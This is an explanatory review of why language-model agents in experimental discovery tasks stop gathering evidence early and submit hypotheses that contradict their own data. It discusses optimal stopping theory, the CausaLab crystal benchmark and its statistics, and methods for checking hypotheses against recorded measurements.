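# Early commitment in language-model agents that test hypotheses: premature conclusions, unused budget and poor fit to collected data

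## How an agent gathers evidence, and when it should stop

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and then acts again. Researchers have given such agents search engines and code interpreters, and more recently experiments to run. In an experimental task, the agent faces a system whose inner workings it cannot see, such as a simulated chemical reaction or a made-up law of gravity, and must find the rule that governs it by experimenting. The agent collects its own data, so it decides both what to measure and when it has measured enough.

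Many agents stop gathering evidence too early. They settle on one explanation after a few results, leave much of their budget unused, and submit that explanation even though it contradicts their own measurements. Early commitment means treating one hypothesis as settled early in a run. It isn't always a mistake, and telling the good cases from the bad ones requires a standard for when an agent should stop, which statisticians developed in the 1940s.

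### The experiment loop

Most of these tasks have the same shape, which Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, write down with a handful of symbols. There is a hidden mechanism, f*. The agent's current guess at it is a hypothesis, h, precise enough to predict the outcome of any experiment. A run then goes like this:

1. The agent chooses an experiment, x.
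2. The environment returns an outcome, y, which f* produces, sometimes with noise on top. The pair (x, y) joins the data collected so far, D.
3. The agent keeps its hypothesis, revises it or proposes a new one.
4. It goes back to step 1, or it submits a final hypothesis and the run ends.

In NewtonBench, one of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues use, f* may be an altered law of gravitation. Each experiment sets two masses and the distance between them, and the outcome is the force. The experiment budget, B, limits how much an agent may experiment in one run. After the run, a scorer with access to f* computes the error, which is how far the submitted hypothesis is from f*. The agent never sees this error. Before submitting, it can only check whether its hypothesis, h, reproduces the data it has collected, D.

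A budget can be a number of experiments or a sum to spend. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum. Its agents can observe a sample of a simulated population, run an experiment on a sample, check the remaining budget, or submit an answer. Each individual in a sample uses a fixed amount of the budget, which is higher for experiments than for observations. The agent therefore has to decide whether it needs more data and, if so, whether to run many rough tests or a few precise ones.

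### Structural causal models

In several benchmarks the hidden mechanism is a structural causal model: a graph of which variables influence which, with an equation for each variable. A very small one has two variables, the pH of a crystal and the frequency at which it resonates, and one arrow, from pH to frequency. The pH takes whatever value the crystal happens to have, and the frequency follows the equation frequency = 50 + 1 × pH. A crystal at pH 50 resonates at 100, and a crystal at pH 80 resonates at 130. (The numbers come from an example that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, a simulated crystal laboratory, put into their agents' instructions.)

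The direction of the arrow matters as much as the equation. Both measurements fit equally well whether pH determines frequency (frequency = pH + 50) or frequency determines pH (pH = frequency − 50). Observing more crystals will never separate the two models, but an intervention will. If the agent raises the pH of the crystal at pH 50 to 80, its frequency will rise to 130 under the first model and stay at 100 under the second. This is a discriminating experiment, meaning one whose result depends on which of the competing hypotheses is true.

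There are two kinds of intervention, and an agent that confuses them will misread its results. Liu and colleagues use "hard" interventions, which replace a variable's whole equation with the chosen value. In CausaLab, an intervention replaces only the constant term, so the variable's causes still affect it. If an agent could intervene on the frequency in the example, a hard intervention at 200 would give 200 at any pH, while setting only the constant to 200 would give 280 at pH 80.

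With three or more variables, an agent can also mistake an indirect effect for a direct one, and Liu and colleagues build their tasks around this problem. If the agent changes X and Y changes, X is somewhere upstream of Y, but its influence may run entirely through a third variable, Z. To find out whether X affects Y directly, the agent has to change X again while holding Z fixed.

### What one more experiment is worth

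The theory of when to stop collecting data grew out of Abraham Wald's wartime work on testing hypotheses one observation at a time, according to the history in *Optimal Stopping and Applications*. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) posed the general problem of deciding, at every stage, whether to stop and take a definite action or continue sampling, when both wrong actions and samples carry a penalty.

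In the notation of the loop, write R(D) for the expected error of the best answer the agent could give on its present data, and c for the price of an experiment in the same units. The simplest version of the rule is to run experiment x only if

R(D) − E[R(D plus the new result)] > c,

where E averages over the results that x might give, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. The left side is the value of the experiment. If no possible result would change the agent's answer, that value is zero.

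Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, analyzes a simple case in which a claim is initially equally likely to be true or false. A wrong verdict carries a loss of β. Each experiment carries a loss of c and points the wrong way with probability ε. The expected loss is β/2 for deciding at once and βε + c for deciding after one experiment.

With β = 10 and ε = 0.2, deciding at once has an expected loss of 5. If an experiment adds 4 to the loss, running one and following its result gives an expected loss of 2 + 4 = 6, so the agent should answer without running any. If an experiment adds 1, the same plan gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is 2 less than answering at once. In that case the agent should run exactly one experiment, however large its budget is.

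Heesen's general results also tend to favor stopping early. If a wrong verdict is no worse than having to run thirteen experiments, it is never worthwhile to run more than one. Even if it is as bad as having to run a hundred, it is never worthwhile to wait until one hypothesis leads by more than four results. These figures hold for two hypotheses and experiments of known, equal reliability. An agent looking for an unknown formula faces the same trade-off between the risk of error and the burden of more experiments, but the figures don't apply to it because it has a much larger space to search.

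Looking only one step ahead can also make an agent stop too early. In this example, β and ε are unchanged, but the penalty per experiment is reduced to 0.1. After one experiment the agent is 80% sure. A second result would either agree with the first or produce a tie, and in both cases the agent could do no better than keep its first answer. The second experiment therefore has no value on its own, and the one-step rule stops the run with a total expected penalty of 2.1. An agent that continues until one side leads by three results has a total expected penalty of about 0.64, which covers roughly five experiments and a small remaining chance of error. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on one-step rules, gives the general result that when looking one step ahead favours continuing, the agent should continue, but when it favours stopping, looking further ahead may still favour continuing.

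What the one-step rule misses is the chance to decide again later with better information. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which treats language-model agents that must choose between working on and passing a problem up at a price, calls this the option value of continuing. The full rule has to work backwards. At the last permitted step the agent can only answer. One step earlier, it compares the expected error of answering now with c plus the expected cost of acting well at the last step, and so on back to the start of the run:

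V(t) = min{ R(D), c + E[V(t+1)] },

where V(t) is the lowest total cost the agent can expect from step t onwards.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) used a guessing game to test when language models stop gathering evidence. One of several boxes holds a prize. The model can commit to a box, or first open one to check it, which multiplies the reward by a factor γ below 1. The best policy is to commit once the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. If that probability is 60%, the model should check when γ is 0.9 and commit when γ is 0.5. Even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could follow this policy when given the probabilities, so calculating when to stop is not especially hard for these systems. In a real task, though, nobody supplies the probabilities, and an agent that is too sure of its hypothesis will undervalue the next experiment.

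### When unspent budget is a fault

On this account, unspent budget is not a fault in itself. When experiments use up resources, the best point to stop may leave most of the budget unspent, and continuing too long also does harm. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer and a search tool that had silently stopped returning anything relevant. The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching until they had used all eight of their actions. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results in a row, it answered 114 of 284 questions correctly. When not forced, it answered only one of the 284 at that point.

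Many discovery benchmarks instead cap the number of experiments and impose no penalty for those within the cap. In Yu and colleagues' formulation, the agent aims to minimise expected error within the budget B, with no penalty per experiment. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting penalty-free evidence to ignoring it (recounted in Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had reached similar arguments decades before. The proof is that the agent can still give its original answer whatever the experiment shows, so running the experiment cannot lower its expected score, and raises it if some result would lead to a better answer.

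The theorem assumes that the agent has definite probabilities, updates them correctly and picks the answer with the best expected result. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not generalise to agents with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible existing theories of how such agents decide. This does little to justify an agent's submitting a formula without checking it.

With the earlier numbers and five free experiments, an agent that stops after one has an expected loss of 2. An agent that runs all five and goes with the majority result is wrong about 6% of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.58. If the first three results agree, though, the agent can stop there and lose nothing, since the last two cannot overturn the majority. Leaving free experiments unused is therefore a fault when they could have resolved remaining doubts, but not when they could no longer change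 the answer.

Extra steps are free only in the sense that they don't lower the score. Each one still takes time and money, as Ding and colleagues point out, and agents don't always know how they will be graded. The basic instructions in Zhang and colleagues' study, for instance, mentioned neither the budget nor that unanswered questions count as wrong. Some agents that quit early may be saving time or money, which the benchmark doesn't count.

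### Early stopping, early commitment and premature commitment

Early stopping is ending a run with budget left, whether or not the answer is right. An agent that quits after three matching results out of five is right to stop early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on real research tasks, describes a much worse case. The model qwen3.7-max wrote down a hypothesis, a rejected alternative and a way to falsify its idea, then ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds without running an experiment. It scored zero. Its last message was that it was ready for the next instruction, so it may have stopped simply to wait for a reply, and nothing in the run shows that it treated the hypothesis as settled.

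An agent can commit to a hypothesis early and still use its whole budget. For example, it might decide after testing two crystals that pH drives the frequency, then use every remaining experiment to estimate the coefficient.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this settling in the model's internal activations. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 search-and-answer questions and compared the activations across runs. When the activations were more alike at the fourth step, the runs tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35), although much of that correlation came from the runs having retrieved the same documents. An agent can settle early on a right answer as well as a wrong one, and similarity did not reliably distinguish the two. Similarity averaged 0.903 on questions the model usually got right and 0.932 on questions where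 it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped.

Mehta and Datta therefore keep the term premature commitment for early settling that "forecloses useful revision". An early commitment is premature when evidence the agent already has, or could still collect within its budget, would have changed its answer. Suppose the agent has seen the crystals at pH 50 and pH 80, concludes that pH drives the frequency, and submits its answer with interventions left. If frequency actually drives pH, the commitment was premature, because one intervention on pH would have exposed the error. If the agent's conclusion is correct, it committed early but happened to be right. The unused budget is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether the commitment was premature.

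The evidence may also already be in the agent's own records. Suppose the agent has raised the pH to 80 and recorded that the frequency stayed at 100, but still submits frequency = 50 + pH, which predicts 130. It could have found the error by checking the hypothesis against the data in D, without running another experiment. Yang and colleagues report similar failures in CausaLab, where the unsuccessful runs ended with about half the budget unspent and with hypotheses that mispredicted the data they had collected.

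## The CausaLab study: half the budget unused and hypotheses that contradict the data

Researchers can use CausaLab, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, to tell whether an agent that answered wrongly lacked data or ignored the data it had. The wrong answer alone doesn't show this. Agents in CausaLab write down a full hypothesis at every step, and a program can compare it with the hidden mechanism and with the agent's own measurements.

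Successful and failed runs both left about half of their interventions unused, but the final equations in successful runs mostly reproduced the agents' measurements. When the researchers added one check before the final answer, accuracy on four-variable tasks rose from 48% to 60%. They conclude that the agents were overconfident. The equations in failed runs did fit the measurements poorly, but overconfidence is only one possible cause, and a gain of 12 points on about 50 episodes could be due to chance.

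### An episode, step by step

The agent plays a scientist on "Planet X", where quantum crystals have properties such as temperature, conductivity and radiation, and each resonates at some frequency. A structural causal model connects the properties and the frequency. The program draws a new model for every episode, so the agent can't answer from memory. The agent knows the names of the properties and whether the equations are linear or quadratic, but not which property affects which, or how strongly.

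The agent starts with a few records of earlier crystals, each listing the crystal's properties and frequency. It can then experiment on one crystal in a device called the property manipulator. Each intervention changes the base value of one property, and the device returns new readings for all the properties and the frequency. The agent can also read the properties of a second crystal, held in a reactor, but not its frequency. It finishes the episode by working out that frequency and setting the reactor to it. All the crystals obey the same equations but have different property values, so copying a frequency from the records won't work.

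A made-up crystal with two properties shows what the agent has to do, and one way to get it wrong. Suppose that temperature raises conductivity and that both raise the frequency:

conductivity = base + 1 × temperature

frequency = 50 + 2 × temperature + 3 × conductivity

The agent sees only the readings:

| Reading | Temperature | Conductivity | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any intervention | 20 | 30 | 180 |
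| After raising temperature by 10 | 30 | 40 | 230 |
| After also raising conductivity by 10 | 30 | 50 | 260 |

A hasty agent might divide each change in frequency by the change it made to the property, which gives 5 for temperature and 3 for conductivity. If it then chooses the constant to match the first reading, its hypothesis is frequency = −10 + 5 × temperature + 3 × conductivity. This equation predicts 260 for the second reading and 290 for the third, but the agent measured 230 and 260. Raising the temperature also raised the conductivity, so the 5 already includes the effect of that rise in conductivity, and the equation counts it twice.

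The agent could correct this without another experiment. Three readings are enough to solve for the three unknown numbers, and doing so gives the true equation.

### A hypothesis that a program can score

At each step the agent fills in a record with five fields. *Memory* contains its running notes, and *thought* contains its reason for the next action. *Past data* lists every measurement so far. *Hypothesis* contains the arrows the agent believes in, an equation for the frequency and a number for each coefficient. *Experiment* contains the next intervention the agent plans.

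Only the hypothesis counts towards the score. A parser turns it into a graph and an equation. If the hypothesis breaks the format, for instance by naming a property that doesn't exist, the system asks the agent to try again, up to two times.

Yang and colleagues score the answer and the mechanism separately. Accuracy is the share of episodes in which the agent sets the right frequency. They measure mechanism recovery mainly with an F1 score on the graph's arrows, which combines precision (the share of the agent's arrows that are real) with recall (the share of real arrows that the agent found). An F1 of 1 means the agent found the whole graph and added nothing false. They use a similar score for the coefficients of the frequency equation.

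### Budget, models and sample size

In the main experiments, the agent gets two records and 4(k − 1) interventions, where k is the number of variables including the frequency. That is four interventions for each property, or 12 in a task with four variables.

The intervention budget is generous. The main tasks have no hidden disturbance, and most have linear equations. If the agent can set every property, it can work out the whole mechanism, including the arrows, from one reading before the experiments and one intervention on each property, using the kind of algebra shown above. A perfect reasoner would therefore need three of the 12 interventions.

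The researchers ran four models on 50 graphs of each size, with one run per graph. GPT-5.2-high was the strongest. The two Qwen3.5 entries are the same open-weight model with and without a reasoning phase before it answers. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each model set the right frequency.

| Variables | Interventions allowed | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2-high | Qwen3.5, thinking | Qwen3.5, non-thinking |
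|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 90 | 100 | 96 | 72 |
| 4 | 12 | 48 | 94 | 52 | 52 |
| 5 | 16 | 18 | 92 | 36 | 22 |
| 6 | 20 | 24 | 80 | 34 | 20 |
| 7 | 24 | 16 | 64 | 36 | 22 |

Each cell has 50 episodes, so a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2-high from four variables upward is far too large to be due to chance. This gap matters because the evidence on early commitment comes from GPT-5-mini alone.

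### Right answers without the whole mechanism

An agent can get the frequency right without recovering the mechanism. In one variant, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-high 20 records of six-variable crystals and no interventions. It set the right frequency in 92% of episodes, but its F1 score for the arrows was 0.47. With five records and up to 20 interventions, it set the right frequency in 80% of episodes and its F1 score was 0.80.

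The project page, *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*, describes the first result as "The right number, the wrong graph," but the detailed scores suggest that the graph was incomplete rather than wrong. Without interventions, the model's precision was 1.00 and its recall 0.32. Every arrow it drew was real, and its frequency equation was entirely correct. The missing arrows were those between one property and another, which the model didn't need for the answer and which often can't be determined from records alone, as with the two crystals in the pH example.

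The drop in accuracy from 92% to 80% is six episodes out of 50, which could be chance. Still, interventions clearly did not improve this model's answers on these tasks, although they did improve its graph.

GPT-5-mini made a different kind of error when the researchers kept the same four-variable graphs but replaced the linear equations with quadratic ones. Its accuracy fell from 48% to 24%, and its coefficient score fell from 0.59 to 0.25, but the precision of the arrows it drew rose from 0.83 to 0.90. It was finding real influences but giving them the wrong coefficients, an error that a comparison with past measurements can expose.

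### How badly the final equations fit

To see whether the agents had made that comparison, Yang and colleagues took the hypothesis on record when the agent in each run committed to an answer, and applied the hypothesis's frequency equation to every measurement the agent had collected. The hypothesis-data fit is the percentage of measurements that the equation reproduces within a numerical tolerance. It does not depend on the arrows between properties.

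According to the project page, the average fit was 90.8% for successful runs and 45.6% for failed ones. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because successful runs were almost bound to fit well. The agent gets its answer by putting the reactor crystal's properties into a frequency equation, and in a world without noise the true equation reproduces every measurement.

A run can fail even when its equation fits the data, because an agent with too little data can write an equation that matches all of its readings but fails on a new crystal. If all the failures had been like that, their average fit would have been close to 100%. The average was 45.6%, so at most 45.6% of the failed runs can have fitted perfectly, since those runs alone would account for the whole average. At least 54% of failed runs therefore ended with an equation that contradicted at least one measurement the agent had already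 made. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the agents in those runs already had data showing that their equations were wrong.

Task difficulty may explain part of the difference in average fit between successful and failed episodes. The researchers base their diagnosis on the four- and five-variable tasks. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 24 of 50 episodes with four variables and nine of 50 with five. If the averages pool both sizes, most of the successes come from the easier tasks and most of the failures from the harder ones.

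There is also some doubt about whether the written hypothesis is always the one the agent used. In a variant with no records and only three interventions, GPT-5.2-high set the right frequency in every four-variable episode, yet its coefficient score was 0.34. It can't have got those answers from the equations credited to it. (This result also sits badly with the paper's summary that agents do poorly on both measures when they have only interventions. That was true of GPT-5-mini, at 32–46% accuracy.)

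One possible reason is how the hypotheses were scored. Several of the paper's tables are based on "exact-context re-evaluation", and the code that Yang and colleagues released includes a re-evaluation step that can call a language model on a finished run. If that step wrote some of the scored hypotheses, they may differ from the agent's own hypotheses when it answered.

In the main experiments, accuracy and the coefficient score agree much better. With four variables, GPT-5.2-high had 94% accuracy and a coefficient score of 0.98, and GPT-5-mini had 48% and 0.59. Even there, the equations from successful runs missed about 9% of their measurements, although a correct equation should fit every measurement in a noiseless world. Bad record-keeping probably also explains some of the misfit in failed runs, but it would have to be very common to account for an average fit of 45.6%.

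### What the unspent interventions can explain

Successful and failed runs stopped at about the same point, so stopping halfway is almost no indication that a run failed. The agents did not fail because they ran out of experiments, since they still had some left when they stopped.

The unused half of the budget also looks less damning given how few experiments these tasks require. A four-variable run that stops halfway has made about six interventions, twice as many as a perfect reasoner would need. An agent that has solved the equations by then has good reason to stop. An agent that has made an algebraic mistake would benefit from the remaining six only if they led it to notice the mistake.

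Yang and colleagues also tried allowing more interventions. With three records of a four-variable crystal, GPT-5-mini scored 60% when allowed no interventions, 62% when allowed three, 64% with six, 66% with 12 and 58% with 24. With five records and six variables, allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 20 gave 30%, 26%, 16% and 26%. Neither series shows a trend clearly distinguishable from noise. But if agents leave much of their budget unused, doubling it may add few experiments. Only a test that made agents keep going would show whether more experiments would have rescued the failed runs.

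The stronger model's results suggest that lack of data was not the main problem. Given three records of a four-variable crystal and no interventions, GPT-5.2-high found the right frequency in every episode, while GPT-5-mini found it in 60%. If both models had the same records, GPT-5-mini failed on evidence that was sufficient for GPT-5.2-high.

Another of the researchers' experiments is hard to reconcile with the paper's view that failure is often "early commitment rather than missing data". They gave GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of well-chosen interventions, called "Golden", instead of letting it choose its own. Accuracy rose from 48% to 90% with four variables and from 24% to 44% with six. The first gain is much too large to be chance, and it is three and a half times the gain from the verification step. With four variables, GPT-5-mini could usually find the answer when the interventions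 were chosen for it, so a large part of its trouble was either in choosing them or in keeping track of the results over a long run.

With the Golden series, the F1 score for the graphs' arrows fell from 0.79 to 0.73 for four variables and from 0.63 to 0.57 for six. According to the project page, this means that an agent learns the structure by choosing its own experiments. A difference of 0.06 seems like weak evidence for that, particularly since the two conditions also differ in how the data reach the agent.

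The unused interventions probably would have helped at least with identifying the causal graph. Yang and colleagues counted how many causal graphs each agent's interventions had failed to tell apart by the end of a run. With four variables, the average was 4.5 for GPT-5-mini and 3.6 for GPT-5.2-high, where 1 would mean that only the true graph was left. By this count, both models stopped while they could still have run experiments to rule out more graphs.

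The count may overstate the remaining uncertainty. GPT-5.2-high had an F1 score of 0.96 on the same tasks, so it evidently got information from its readings that the count leaves out, presumably from the sizes of the effects. And because the reactor task rewards only the frequency, the arrows an agent leaves unresolved when it stops may not affect its answer.

### What the instructions told the agents to do

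The agents' instructions may also explain why the hypotheses fit the data poorly. They tell the agent to build its frequency equation by reasoning about causes, "NOT by curve-fitting past_data", and repeat the point in several places. This was probably meant to stop agents from mistaking correlation for causation. In the main tasks, though, the frequency is determined exactly by its causes and affects nothing else, so solving for the equation that fits all the readings is the right method if the readings vary enough.

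An agent that takes the instruction seriously may fall back on dividing one change by another, as in the made-up crystal, and so count indirect effects twice. It may also think it has been told not to compare its equation with old data. Other instructions encourage it to leave its numbers alone. It should copy its previous hypothesis forward at each step, change only what new evidence bears on, and keep known coefficients unless something contradicts them. Once it moves to the reactor, it should keep the hypothesis "frozen". An agent that notices its mistake while calculating the final answer might therefore submit a corrected number but leave the faulty equation on record.

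The repeated warning can't be the whole cause of the misfit, since GPT-5.2-high did well on the main tasks and the successful GPT-5-mini runs mostly fitted their data. The instructions also don't forbid checking, and keeping a coefficient "unless contradicted" requires the agent to notice contradictions. But a weaker model could easily follow the warning and miss that the exception calls for checking, in which case the poor fit would partly result from following instructions. Running the same graphs without the warning would show how large the effect is.

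The reactor could account for some of the unspent budget. It permanently locks the property manipulator, but the instructions are inconsistent about whether this happens when the agent opens the reactor or when it sets the reactor's frequency. The reactor's menu also shows the properties of the crystal whose frequency the agent has to find. An agent that expected the lock only after setting the frequency might open the reactor just to read those properties, intending to come back, and find that it could no longer experiment.

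Such a run would have stopped early without committing to anything. It would be easy to spot because the agent's record would include a planned next experiment that never took place. The lock can't explain why an equation contradicts earlier readings, and accidental lockouts may be rare because the instructions warn about the lock so often.

Agents are also instructed to move on once they have "extracted all useful information", and they get no reward for using the whole budget. Each intervention takes several actions, and the agent must write out its whole list of measurements again with every action. Stopping at half the budget is a reasonable response to those instructions if the agent believes its equation is right.

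The researchers call that belief overconfidence. They infer it from behavior, because the record has no field for an agent to state its confidence. An agent that never thought to check its equation, or that thought checking was against the rules, would behave the same way as one that felt certain.

### Whether one check helped

In the verification step, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare its final hypothesis with its collected data before committing to it. Accuracy on the four-variable tasks rose from 48% to 60%. If both figures come from 50 episodes, as in the main results, the number of correct answers rose from 24 to 30.

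Treating the two sets of episodes as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.48 × 0.52/50 + 0.60 × 0.40/50) ≈ 0.099,

or about 10 points. The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from roughly −7 to +31 points. If the check did nothing at all, a difference at least this large in one direction or the other would still turn up more than a fifth of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 12 points, the researchers would have needed about 270 episodes in each condition.

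Testing the same graphs with and without the check would allow a sharper comparison, because only the episodes whose outcome changed would matter. A net gain of six could mean that the check corrected six failed runs and caused no new failures. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. With seven corrections and one new failure, the probability rises to about 7%, and with eight and two it is 11%. The result is therefore convincing only if the check almost never turned a right answer into a wrong one. That is plausible if the check was the only thing that changed, but less so if the researchers reran each episode from the start, because some outcomes would then change anyway.

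In a separate set of experiments from the same study, GPT-5-mini also reached 60% with three records, no interventions and no verification step. The two sets are only loosely comparable, but one more record may have helped as much as the verification step.

Even if the gain is real, it is unclear why the check worked. The check gives the model another chance to think about the problem, and extra thinking might help whether or not it concerns the data. It also has the model compare its hypothesis with past data, which the main instructions seem to discourage, so it may partly fix a problem that those instructions created. A fair test would include a third group of agents that get the same amount of extra thinking but are not asked to check the data, and a fourth that never see the warning against fitting.

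The check also left many detectable errors uncorrected. GPT-5-mini failed 26 of the 50 four-variable episodes. If at least 54% of those failures contradicted the agent's own data, as in the failed runs overall, then at least 14 contained an error that a comparison could have revealed, whereas the check produced a net gain of six. An agent that notices its equation is wrong still has to find the right one. In the made-up crystal, it would have to work out that temperature acts partly through conductivity.

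### How far the result reaches

The researchers present CausaLab as a controlled stress test. Its invented systems are small, with three to seven variables and mostly linear equations, and interventions do exactly what the agent asks. Real measurements are noisier, so a correct hypothesis may not fit every reading. In some variants the researchers added a hidden disturbance that shifted the frequency after every intervention, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to between 26% and 40%. An agent that demanded a perfect match would reject even the true equation in these variants.

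The choice of model limits the result more. GPT-5.2-high failed only three of its 50 main episodes with four variables, so there were hardly any failures to diagnose and little room for a verification step to help. Failures were common with seven variables, where it scored 64%, but the published diagnosis doesn't cover them.

All four models are now well behind the strongest ones. Some newer models still stop early. On one set of long tasks in *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped at a median of 21% of their budget. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated biobank, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used more than 90% of an enlarged budget, without a detectable change in their scores.

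## Checking a hypothesis against the data the agent has collected

The check that Yang and colleagues applied to the final equations in CausaLab works in any task where a hypothesis predicts results. It detects when an agent submits a hypothesis its data already refute, but not when an agent stops while several hypotheses still fit everything it has measured. An agent that submits one of those hypotheses gets a perfect score even though its answer may be wrong.

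### Replaying the records

To measure hypothesis-data fit, take each experiment xᵢ in the agent's records, compute the result h(xᵢ) that the hypothesis predicts, and compare it with the recorded result yᵢ. Two common scores for n records are:

share fitted = (number of records with |h(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ τ) / n

mean squared error = (1/n) × Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The tolerance, τ, is the largest error that still counts as a match. It should be about as large as the noise, or just large enough to allow for rounding if there is no noise.

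Suppose a crystal's frequency f depends on its temperature T and conductivity C, and the agent can set T and C independently. The true rule is f = 20 + 2T + C. The agent thinks only temperature matters and proposes f = 40 + 3T.

| T | C | Measured f | Predicted by 40 + 3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 40 | 120 | 130 |

The wrong rule fits two of the three records (67%), and its mean squared error is 100/3, or about 33. The data contain no noise, so the one miss is enough to refute the rule.

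Summary scores can make that miss look harmless. The wrong rule has an R² of 0.92, meaning it accounts for 92% of the variation in the results. It would score perfectly with a tolerance of 10 or on median error. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that divides each error by the size of the measured result and takes the median, which is zero in this example. Murphy notes that the median limits the influence of outliers but can delay the system's response to a single informative failure. When there is little noise, a list of the mismatches is more useful than any average.

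The replay also has to cover all the records, because revising a hypothesis to fit one record can make it fail on others it used to fit. If the agent lowers its constant to fit the third record, it gets f = 30 + 3T, which correctly gives 120 for that record but now misses the first two by 10 each.

In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents write their theory of an unfamiliar game as a program. A replay tool runs the program on every recorded move and lists the mismatches. In one game, an agent without the tool revised its program to suit the current level, and the program's agreement with the full history dropped from 97.7% to 65.2%. An agent with the tool ended the same game with a program that reproduced 99.6% of its history.

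### Hypotheses written in prose

A computer can check a hypothesis against the collected data only if it can run the hypothesis. CausaLab makes hypotheses runnable by having agents fill in a fixed form, and Zeng and colleagues do so by having agents write code. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), the agent pairs each claim in ordinary language with a small program that returns "true", "false" or "not applicable" for each stored observation.

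The third value, "not applicable", allows for claims that hold only under some conditions, but it also lets an agent protect a bad rule. In the example, f = 40 + 3T is true of crystals whose conductivity is exactly 20 more than their temperature, so an agent could limit the rule to those crystals, mark the third record "not applicable" and report no contradictions. The share of covered records that fit the claim therefore means little unless the share of all records that the claim covers is also known.

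A hypothesis written in plain English has to be translated into code before a program can check it. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a game in which agents look for hidden rules about scenes of colored blocks. A language model translates each guess into code, and if that fails, a language model judges directly whether the guess matches the hidden rule. The judge was needed for 2–6% of guesses, depending on the agent.

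When the researchers checked the games by hand, they found a wrong rule that the system had accepted and some correct guesses that had been translated into wrong code. They fixed these cases, but translation errors are a particular problem for measuring fit because they make an agent appear to contradict its data when the rule it stated fits.

Writing hypotheses as code may also help the agent. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on ten games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to discover the rules. The score compares the agent's progress and number of actions with those of first-time human players. The full system scored 72.9%, compared with 62.3% without the replay tool and 58.8% when the agent kept its theory in prose. The agent can't run a prose theory to check it or to plan its moves, so the loss of checking probably explains only part of the drop to 58.8%.

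### When several hypotheses fit

Suppose the agent had stopped after its first two records. The rule f = 40 + 3T matches both exactly, so the share fitted is 100% and the mean squared error is zero. This is no evidence for the rule, because a formula of this shape has two adjustable numbers and the agent can make it pass through any two records taken at different temperatures.

At least three other simple rules fit both records just as well. The table shows each rule's predictions for the two records and for three possible new experiments.

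| Rule | T=10, C=30 (done) | T=20, C=40 (done) | T=30, C=50 | T=30, C=40 | T=50, C=10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 + 3T | 70 | 100 | 130 | 130 | 190 |
| 20 + 2T + C (true) | 70 | 100 | 130 | 120 | 130 |
| T + 2C | 70 | 100 | 130 | 110 | 70 |
| 3C − 20 | 70 | 100 | 130 | 100 | 10 |

The existing records can't separate the rules because C is 20 more than T in both. An experiment at T = 30 and C = 50 would repeat that pattern, so all four rules would predict the result correctly, and the agent would have a third matching record without learning which rule is true. Setting C to 40 instead gives 120, which only the true rule predicts. In the experiment at T = 50 and C = 10, the rules' predictions differ by much more, so it would work even if the readings were off by 10 or 20.

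When an agent submits the wrong formula f = 40 + 3T, the remedy depends on how many records it has collected. An agent with three records needs to check the formula against them again. The first two records fit the formula, so an agent that has only those needs to run another experiment to find the error.

One way to detect the second problem is to list the rules that still fit and count them. In the example, four rules on the list survive two records and one survives the experiment at T = 30 and C = 40. Murphy's system goes a step further and measures how much the surviving models disagree about each possible experiment, a:

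V(a) = Σ p(m) × (prediction of m − average prediction)²

The sum runs over the models, m, and p(m) is each model's current probability. If the four rules are equally probable, V is 0 at T = 30 and C = 50, 125 at T = 30 and C = 40, and 4,500 at T = 50 and C = 10. The system then runs the experiment with the highest V it can find.

However, the count depends on which rules are on the list. If the true rule is missing, the only rule left may only be the best of a poor set. Murphy acknowledges that the probabilities leave out any model that nobody has proposed.

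An agent can also test a rule without a list, by predicting the result of a new experiment before running it. An agent that had settled on f = 40 + 3T would predict 130 at T = 30 and C = 40, measure 120, and know that something was wrong. But a successful prediction supports a rule only if other plausible rules would have failed. For example, f = 40 + 3T would pass this test at T = 30 and C = 50 even though it is wrong.

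### Good predictions without the rule in ZendoWorld

The ZendoWorld results show how large the gap can be between predicting well and finding the correct rule. Each of the 28 games has a hidden rule, such as "an odd number of pieces". The player starts with one scene that obeys the rule and one that breaks it, then builds new scenes and predicts whether each will obey it. After a correct prediction, the player may guess the rule, and if the guess is wrong, the player receives a counterexample. The game ends when the player finds the rule or has used all 30 allowed scenes.

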